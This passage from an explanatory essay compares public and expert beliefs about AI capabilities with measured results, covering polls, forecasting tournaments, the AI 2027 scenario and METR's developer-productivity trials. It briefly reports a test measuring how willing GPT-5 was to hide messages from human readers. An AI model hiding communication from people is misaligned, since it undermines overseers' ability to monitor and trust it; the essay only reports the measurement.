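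The bar exam would suit such an experiment because Martínez has estimated GPT-4's rank in several groups. One group of participants would read that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test-takers. Another would read that it scored in the top 10% of February candidates, most of whom had failed before. A control group would read only that GPT-4 had taken the exam. Everyone would estimate the percentage of successful first-time candidates who had scored below GPT-4. Martínez's calculation gives 45%, so an average guess of 80% in the first group would be 35 points too high. The control group's average would show how much of that error people would make without reading the claim.

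Half of each group would also read one of GPT-4's essays, to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the model's fluency. Finally, the experimenters could ask readers how often the model would get a simple clerical task right, such as copying a date from a contract. If the headline raised those guesses too, readers would be doing what Ana did with the exam question.

If people's guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 participants in each of the three groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points. Vafa and colleagues paid respondents $2.50 each for a survey of about 12 minutes, and at that rate 1,200 people would cost $3,000.

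## What the public believes AI can do

Experiments can show what changes people's beliefs about AI, but surveys are needed to find out what the public already believes. Pollsters ask about attitudes (is AI good for society?), mechanism (how does a chatbot produce an answer?) and performance (does AI translate better than a translator?). Someone can dislike AI and misunderstand how it works but still judge its performance accurately. For example, a translator might dread AI, imagine that it looks sentences up in a phrase book, and still estimate correctly that it gets 95 out of 100 sentences right. Only that estimate can be compared with a test score, and most polls don't ask for such estimates.

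### Wary of AI but using it more

In September 2026 the research centre AP-NORC polled 2,140 US adults, of whom 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center had found in February that 63% of its 5,119 respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the Pew survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good.

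None of this shows that people think AI is incompetent, since someone may want it to slow down because it is already good at her job. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect harm to society (48%, compared with 37% of those over 50), yet people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked separately about generative AI's capabilities and its impact, and found that opinions of its capabilities were generally more favourable. About 93% of that sample used the technology, so the result is weak evidence about people who avoid it.

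Attitudes also vary between countries in ways that performance can't explain. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 British adults, found that people who expected language models to do more good than harm outnumbered those who expected the reverse. When AP-NORC (2026) asked 1,036 Americans a similar question about AI that summer, 52% expected more harm than good and 14% expected more good than harm. Chatbots don't work better in Britain, so the difference must come from people's hopes and fears or from differences between the questions. Performance can't explain the gap between the American public and AI experts either. In a 2025 Pew comparison that KIRO 7 reported, more than three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, but only 24% of the public did.

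Questions about trust come closer to measuring beliefs about AI's performance. In the same AP-NORC survey, 49% were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable and factual. The figure was about two-thirds in 2024, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring poll of 1,099 adults, found that 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45% trusted it little or not at all.

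These figures are hard to translate into beliefs about accuracy, because a person who is "not very confident" might think that 60% of a chatbot's answers are right, or that 95% are and the other 5% could kill someone. The rise in confidence since 2024 is equally hard to interpret, because models improved over the same two years. People could have become more confident and still underestimate the models by more than they did before.

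Small differences between polls deserve little weight. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, while AP-NORC found 11% that summer. Daily use is very unlikely to have halved in six months, so differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap, which is far larger than either poll's margin of error.

### Looking up answers or guessing words

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed their data:

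| What the AI is doing | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, as 27% chose the word-guessing answer and 44% chose the database. Only 51% of the public knew that these systems can make things up, and users (49%) were no more likely to know it than non-users (52%). People evidently learn little about how a chatbot works by using it.

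Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't check whether people who chose the database answer trust chatbots more than everyone else does. The answer key is also a little harsh, because it is based on the model alone, and many chatbots now search the web before they reply. A user who has watched one list its sources is describing the whole product, and has some reason to say that it looks things up.

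People also lack words for what chatbots do. Interviewees in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* resorted to "thinking" and "reading". Their beliefs can't be inferred from these verbs alone, and the same is true of researchers who write that a model "knows" something.

### "Glorified autocomplete" and "superhuman reasoners"

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin calls such informal explanations folk theories and points out that experts hold them too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) contrasts dismissive slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" and "the average of the internet" with inflated ones such as "superhuman reasoners". Each presents something true about language models as a complete account of them.

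Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, and the mistake in the autocomplete theory is to infer from this what the finished product can't do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the current population of a town. The model predicts that the most suitable next text is a search command. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then predicts an answer using that result. The model has only predicted tokens, but the product has looked up a fact that may not have existed when training ended. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those lower scores come from more than one model, so the tools probably explain much of the difference but may not explain all of it.

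Calling a model "the average of the internet" confuses what it has learned with what it usually prints. If a user asks for a dog's name, the model might give "Bella" a probability of 5%, "Max" 4%, and thousands of rarer names a tiny share each. At the lowest temperature, the software prints "Bella" every time, and a user who asks ten times will conclude that the model has learned only one name. At a higher temperature, it prints other names too. Lin also cites research in which stories written with a model's help were more alike than stories written without it, so the slogan does describe a real experience. But the settings, prompts and later training contribute to the sameness, and people can change them.

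People who hold the superhuman theory infer from impressive results that a model will do well at everything, or that it has a mind with its own beliefs and aims. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who had GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without it, a difference that chance could explain. Anyone who thought of GPT-4 as a superhuman diagnostician would have expected them to do at least as well as GPT-4 alone. In a follow-up trial, doctors and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy then reached 82% to 85%, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

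The best way to judge both theories is to test their predictions. In 2026, models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, which they shouldn't be able to do if they were only autocomplete in the dismissive sense. But a well-known model also failed about half of some Japanese comprehension questions that native speakers found easy, which shouldn't happen if models were superhuman reasoners.

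Lin doesn't count how many people hold each theory, and the number can't be worked out from the poll that Mishra reanalysed. The 28% who said that AI guesses the next words were right about the mechanism, but some of them may have concluded that a system that works this way can't do anything difficult. If so, some of the respondents who best understand how chatbots work could be among those who most underrate them.

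### AI against translators, drivers and professors

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,122 adult US citizens how capable AI was at ten tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally". The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers in YouGov's 2025 poll for seven of them:

| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
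| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 14% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

In 2025, more respondents rated AI below professionals than above them on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were translation and software, though the margin for software could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the view that hype has convinced most of the public that models match or beat people. A large minority may still overrate AI, since 41% thought it was at least equal to professionals at diagnosis.

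It's hard to say whether the respondents were right, because the question doesn't name a model or the conditions. Someone who answered that AI diagnoses better than doctors could have cited Microsoft's test against unaided generalists, announced two months earlier. But in another test, which could support the opposite answer, ordinary people with a chatbot identified their condition less often than people with a search engine. For translation, the answer depends on the languages.

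In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adults whether AI can think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. Opinion was closer on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse), and more respondents rated AI worse than people on creativity (37%) than better (25%).

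The same poll gives good reason to doubt that "human-level" means the same thing to everybody. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by four points and the average college professor by one. If they were placing AI on a single scale of human ability, we would expect its lead to shrink more between the two. They also put AI ahead of Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15. It is hard to see how AI could be that far ahead of both parties' supporters but only slightly ahead of the average American. YouGov attributes this to people marking down the other party more than they marked up their own, which means the question about AI's thinking partly measured Americans' opinions of each other.

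People rating AI also don't all have the same technology in mind. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026), while 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3% mentioned search engines (Gottfried et al., *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026).

### Estimates checked against results

Very few studies ask people for a number and then compare it with a result. The largest is Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future*, in which a company that runs AI evaluations collected 7.8 million predictions about GPT-5 before its results were public. Users predicted how often it would win against other models at various skills. The table puts their estimates beside those of the 911 people whom Dreyfuss and Raux asked about ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics problems:

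| What people estimated | Average estimate | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's wins at deceptive communication | 72% | 24.4% | +48 points |
| GPT-5's wins across all skills | 72.4% | 65.8% | +7 points |
| ChatGPT's success on the easiest maths problems, 2023 | 90% | about 80% | +10 points |
| ChatGPT's success on the hardest maths problems, 2023 | 65% | about 80% | −15 points |

Recall's figures suggest that people overestimated GPT-5 mainly on deception, although the company concludes that they systematically overestimated it across domains. Recall lists eight skills and reports an overall error of 6.6 points. If the skills counted equally, the 48-point error on deception would account for about six of those points. The other seven skills would then have an average error of less than one point, though errors in opposite directions could be cancelling out.

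Overrating GPT-5 on deception meant expecting it to behave worse than it did, because the test measured how willing a model was to hide messages from human readers. Recall reasonably asks whether fear shaped the forecasts, but that would be very different from being bewitched by advertising. The participants had chosen to join a prediction site, so they may differ a good deal from the public. GPT-5's opponents were other models, so the results can't show whether anyone was wrong about human-level performance.

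Neither study splits these errors by how much people use AI, but opinion polls show that heavier users think more highly of it. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, heavy users were more likely than people who rarely or never used AI to say that it beats humans on facts, on complex reasoning and on creativity. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* found that most non-users had a negative opinion of AI's capabilities, while users were overwhelmingly positive.

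If heavy users of chatbots rate them more highly than non-users do, that could mean that chatbots bewitch the people who talk to them most, or that non-users underestimate them. An opinion poll can't settle which, because it measures what people believe and not how well the model performs. Suppose heavy users think a model succeeds at some task 80% of the time and non-users think 45%. If the true rate is 75%, the heavy users are nearly right and the non-users are 30 points too low. If it is 50%, the non-users are nearly right and the heavy users are 30 points too high.

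Most chatbot users have noticed mistakes. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% had come across inaccurate information from chatbots in the previous 30 days, though a third of those said it happened rarely. People can report only the errors they notice, so a careful user may report more than a credulous one who received the same answers.

### Impressions that go out of date

An Economist/YouGov poll in February 2026 found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly (YouGov, 2026), so 40% had tried it without making a habit of it. Some of them will have formed their opinion on a free chatbot a year or more earlier. Paid chatbots were already better then, and both kinds have improved since.

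Suppose the best available model succeeded at a task 20% of the time two years ago, 50% a year ago and 80% today. A third of the public last tried the best model at each of those dates, and everyone correctly remembers its success rate and assumes it hasn't changed. Their average estimate would be 50%, which is 30 points too low, even though nobody misjudged what they saw and no company or critic misled them.

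People who read about AI can still have outdated beliefs about what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how academic papers in five applied fields report AI capabilities. A paper may appear long after its experiments, test a weaker model because that was the one the researchers could access, and leave out details of how they ran it. Those details matter because models that fail when simply asked a question often succeed with better prompts and tools. A nurse who reads a new journal article in 2026 may therefore be learning how a 2024 model performed without that help.

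The tests that pollsters use to catch misconceptions can become outdated too. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes an older true-or-false quiz from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Only 16% of 1,547 American adults passed by answering at least 12 of the 20 questions correctly. The statement that AI can write basic software by itself was scored as false, but chatbots now do this routinely. Someone who overrated AI by answering "true" would now be right, even if they had learned nothing about AI since.

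Public expectations of AI have changed little. In an earlier YouGov poll, 55% expected AI to translate better than professionals within a decade and 43% expected it to create better software. In August 2025 the figures were 57% and 44%. Either people had already allowed for the progress in between or they hadn't taken much notice of it. A Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), gives some support to the second explanation, since a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. But people don't always remember their old expectations accurately, and someone can be surprised by how fast AI improves while still overrating what it does today.

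### What people do, and invented citations in court

People don't always know how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. Actual use was significantly higher than predicted on eight of the 12 easy tasks and three of the 12 difficult ones. So a survey can understate reliance on AI even when people answer honestly. But using a chatbot to find a synonym is harmless, and showing that people overrate a model requires cases where they relied on it when they shouldn't have.

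Court filings with invented citations are the best-known examples of misplaced trust in chatbots. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, it produces plausible names of cases that never existed, and the lawyer submits them to a judge. Lin notes that after *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case that exposed such citations, courts began ordering lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify their filings. A lawyer who submits these citations has risked her reputation on the chatbot's answer, which is stronger evidence of misplaced trust than answering "a fair amount" in a poll.

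A count of these filings can't show how common the misplaced trust is. Suppose courts identify 1,000 of them in a year. If lawyers used chatbots to prepare 50,000 filings, that is 2%, but if they used them for 5 million, it is 0.02%. The count could also double because twice as many lawyers use chatbots, or because opposing lawyers have started checking every citation, even if lawyers' trust in chatbots hasn't changed. It also leaves out mistakes caused by too little trust, because nobody records when a lawyer loses a case after refusing to use a chatbot that would have found the winning precedent.

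Relying on a wrong answer isn't always foolish. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin also discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its own chatbot. A customer can believe what an airline's website says about the airline's policies without thinking the software has a superhuman mind.

We can learn even less from the filings about whether publicity is to blame. The same brief could come from a lawyer who believed an advertisement, one who thinks, like 45% of the public, that AI looks up its answers in a database, or one who knew that chatbots invent cases but ran out of time to check.

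## What experts believed and what then happened

The lawyers who filed invented citations weren't AI specialists, and one might expect better judgement from people who build or study language models. Many of them say that AI is overhyped, which is an opinion. But some experts have also recorded estimates of how likely a particular result was, or how much AI would speed up a particular kind of work, and those estimates can be compared with what happened.

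### What AI researchers think of the hype

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared it and drew on a survey of 475 AI researchers. In the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that 79% of respondents who answered the question disagreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality" of AI research and development, including 32% who strongly disagreed.

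Only 36% of the respondents, about 171 people, answered this part of the survey, and Brooks warns that they selected themselves. The statement also doesn't specify whose perception it means or in which direction it might be wrong, so a researcher who thought that the public underrated AI should have disagreed too. Brooks takes the answers to mean that perceptions were overblown. He is probably right about most of the answers, since 74% agreed in the next question that hype was driving the direction of research. But the survey didn't ask which abilities people overrated or by how much, so no test result could show that the 79% were right or wrong.

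A larger survey from about the same time did include a forecast that could be checked. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

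That doesn't refute the AAAI respondents, since people in early 2025 may well have overrated the models of that time while researchers underrated how fast models would improve. It does show that researchers can expect far too little of AI even when many of them think it is overhyped. Researchers' worries also don't show how capable they think present models are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this because of what today's models do, or only because of what later ones might do.

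### Olympiad gold and other surprises

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looks back at the 38 of its 172 questions that have been settled. Four were about AI test results. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the reading of long passages. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened:

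| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

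*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For Olympiad gold, the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835 and the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955, both much worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Suppose someone gives 8.6% to each of 100 events and nine of them happen. The forecasts score 0.835 on each of those nine but only 0.007 on each of the other 91, so the average is 0.08, much better than the coin's 0.25. However, all four AI results surprised the forecasters in the same direction, which does count against them. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a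 chance of about 1 in 500 that all of them would happen, and the superforecasters' about 3 in 100,000. Those odds overstate how wrong the forecasters were, because the results weren't independent. Faster progress in language models would improve all four at once. Even so, the table strongly suggests that the forecasters underestimated AI progress.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was.

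The experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, so knowing the field seems to have helped a little. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that continued the existing trend.

### An expert panel that keeps falling behind

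The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects new forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast earns a respectable Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect that OpenAI published its solution 14 years before the deadline.

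In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out in a comment that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved, a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. With 15 problems, the score's margin of error is more than 20 points either way. The experts' forecast was too low, but this result is a poor measure of by how much.

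In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. If a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour and does worse on longer ones, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

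METR's later measurements suggest that progress sped up further. It reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, but at a 50% success rate, so this figure isn't comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours. Earlier that month, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

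When the same panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 a second time, nine months after the first, the experts' average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The small change may be reasonable, since someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 needn't revise that forecast because AI reached a given score on a programming test sooner than expected.

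### Where forecasters expected too much

The forecasts scored so far don't support the idea that experts underrate AI on tests but overrate its effects on the economy, where old software and cautious managers slow its adoption. Todd, a member of the panel, reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Longer-range economic forecasts, such as those that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected from experts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, will take years to score.

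Todd has a personal interest in this verdict, because critics accused him of believing companies' hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also scores his own forecasts, and most of those he got wrong were too low as well. For example, he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

If exaggerated claims about language models made anyone's forecasts too high, it should have been people who expected very fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of one such group, 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

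| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

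The experts overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too low on the rest. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to the experts' judgment. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions held the scores down, but it wrote before OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 problems. If a model could pass those 82 only by remembering the answers, it could not otherwise score above 83.6%, which is below the forecast of 88%. A contributor to the blog Planned Obsolescence who took the same survey had a similar record, with forecasts somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue.

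*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent, predicted faster progress than almost any median forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, a step that the scenario put a year away takes about 18 months. The scenario clearly overestimated the pace, but this was a smaller error than forecasting 2054 for the kind of solution that OpenAI published in 2026.

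Company leaders have also been too optimistic. Todd thinks they were only slightly so, since anyone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done pretty well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a much worse record. Of five well-known predictions that it considers settled, it counts only Olympiad gold as correct. The misses include radiologists becoming obsolete by 2021 and AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and five is very few, so its 20% success rate isn't an estimate of how often leaders are right. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

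### The programmers who thought they were faster

All of these forecasts were about models that didn't exist yet. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked about tools people could already use. Their trial for METR is the clearest measured case of experts overrating AI.

The researchers recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs that their project needed. One job was to fix a tool for splitting text into sentences, which was treating every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with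 it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. In this case it wasn't, and the job took 24 minutes.

The programmers completed 246 such jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed they could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

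*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without it) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate guesses. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results come to this:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
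| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made their work 20% shorter, when it had made it 19% longer, an error of 39 percentage points. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so even at the low end they overestimated the time saved by 22 points. The machine-learning experts, who knew most about the models, made a larger error than the programmers.

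The programmers could generally tell which jobs would take longer. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They misjudged only how AI would affect the time. One likely reason is that each job was done only once, so a programmer who spent two hours on it with AI couldn't see that it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes by hand. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, which can make it seem shorter.

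Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for it to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable: the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
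- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers have about how things are done.

### Objections and a second trial

Sixteen people is a small sample, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Inexperience with Cursor is a weak objection, because those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the rest. The choice of people and projects matters more, because the study provides little evidence about beginners or about experts starting something new. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and found that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

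METR (2025) worried that people would take the trial as proof that AI tools are useless. It had recently shown that models could complete tasks that take people one or two hours. Both findings can be true. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but left out documentation or tests that the maintainers require. Such a solution would pass an automatic test of its core, but a maintainer would still have an hour of work to do.

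Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Its February report (METR, 2026) covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the other 47, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than estimated.

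By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back jobs they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Holding back such jobs can make the study understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of 100 minutes each, and AI saves 60 minutes on four of them and nothing on the other six. AI cuts his total time by 24%. If he keeps two of those four jobs out of the study, it finds a saving of 120 minutes in 800, or 15%.

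Programmers' reluctance to work without AI may show only that they believe it helps, and the first trial showed that this belief can be wrong. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. But the tools had improved considerably since the first trial, and the ten returning programmers went from a measured slowdown to a probable gain. The safest conclusion is that the 19% slowdown was real for the programmers and tools in the first trial, but can't be assumed to hold for AI in late 2026.

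People may have kept misjudging how AI affected their own work even after the slowdown ended. When METR (2026) surveyed people in May about how much value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it looked at. METR suspects that they were thinking of the earlier gap between feeling and measurement. If so, knowing about one measured mistake restrained their estimates more than general expertise in machine learning had restrained those of the 54 outside experts. The staff's estimates could also be too low, since the survey had nothing to check them against.

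### Why the errors go both ways

Incentives explain some of this. A chief executive who is raising money gains more from a bold prediction than he loses if it fails. Researchers who call the field overhyped have interests too, because hype about one kind of AI draws money and students away from other kinds. Superforecasters are rewarded for accuracy, but they built their reputations largely on questions where the safest bet is that little will change. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that always predicting no change did well in its tournament for that reason. That habit probably made their AI forecasts much less accurate. Incentives don't explain the programming trial well, though, because neither the programmers nor the outside experts had anything to gain from guessing too high.

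Old information accounts for more of the underestimates. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so an expert who last looked closely a year ago may have an accurate view of models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long as current models can. The forecasting writer Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still thinks that was probably true at the time. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting contest, and he had changed his mind. He works with a company that makes such systems, but the contest's leaderboard is public.

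Experts can also know the latest score and still project future scores wrongly. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it was better seen as a doubling. Starting from 2%, adding two points per period gives 10% after four periods, while doubling gives 32%. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, which may be why the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey were too low on Cybench, which started at 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the newest model already scored about 72%.

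The overestimates in METR's trial have a different source. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, so a forecast of 38% was a sensible reading of the literature. But the 56% came from programmers writing a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests. They didn't have to fit it into a million lines of existing code or satisfy another maintainer. The experts applied a good estimate of AI's performance on a self-contained exercise to a job with many more requirements.

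The same person can have both habits. A machine-learning researcher might give AI an 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold because she underrates how fast models improve, and predict a 38% programming speed-up because she overrates how much of a programmer's work is like a test. Averaging these errors to conclude that experts are roughly right about AI would be wrong for the same reason that Ana and Ben weren't jointly right about tax questions.

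### Forecasts and beliefs about today's models

A forecast of AI progress combines a belief about what AI can do now with a belief about how fast it will improve, so a wrong forecast doesn't show which belief was wrong. Suppose an expert thinks the best model scores 20% on a test and will gain ten points in a year, but it already scores 35% and gains 15 points. Her forecast of 30% is 20 points below the result of 50%, and 15 of those points come from underrating the present model. If the survey had included the current score, she would have forecast 45%, only five points too low.

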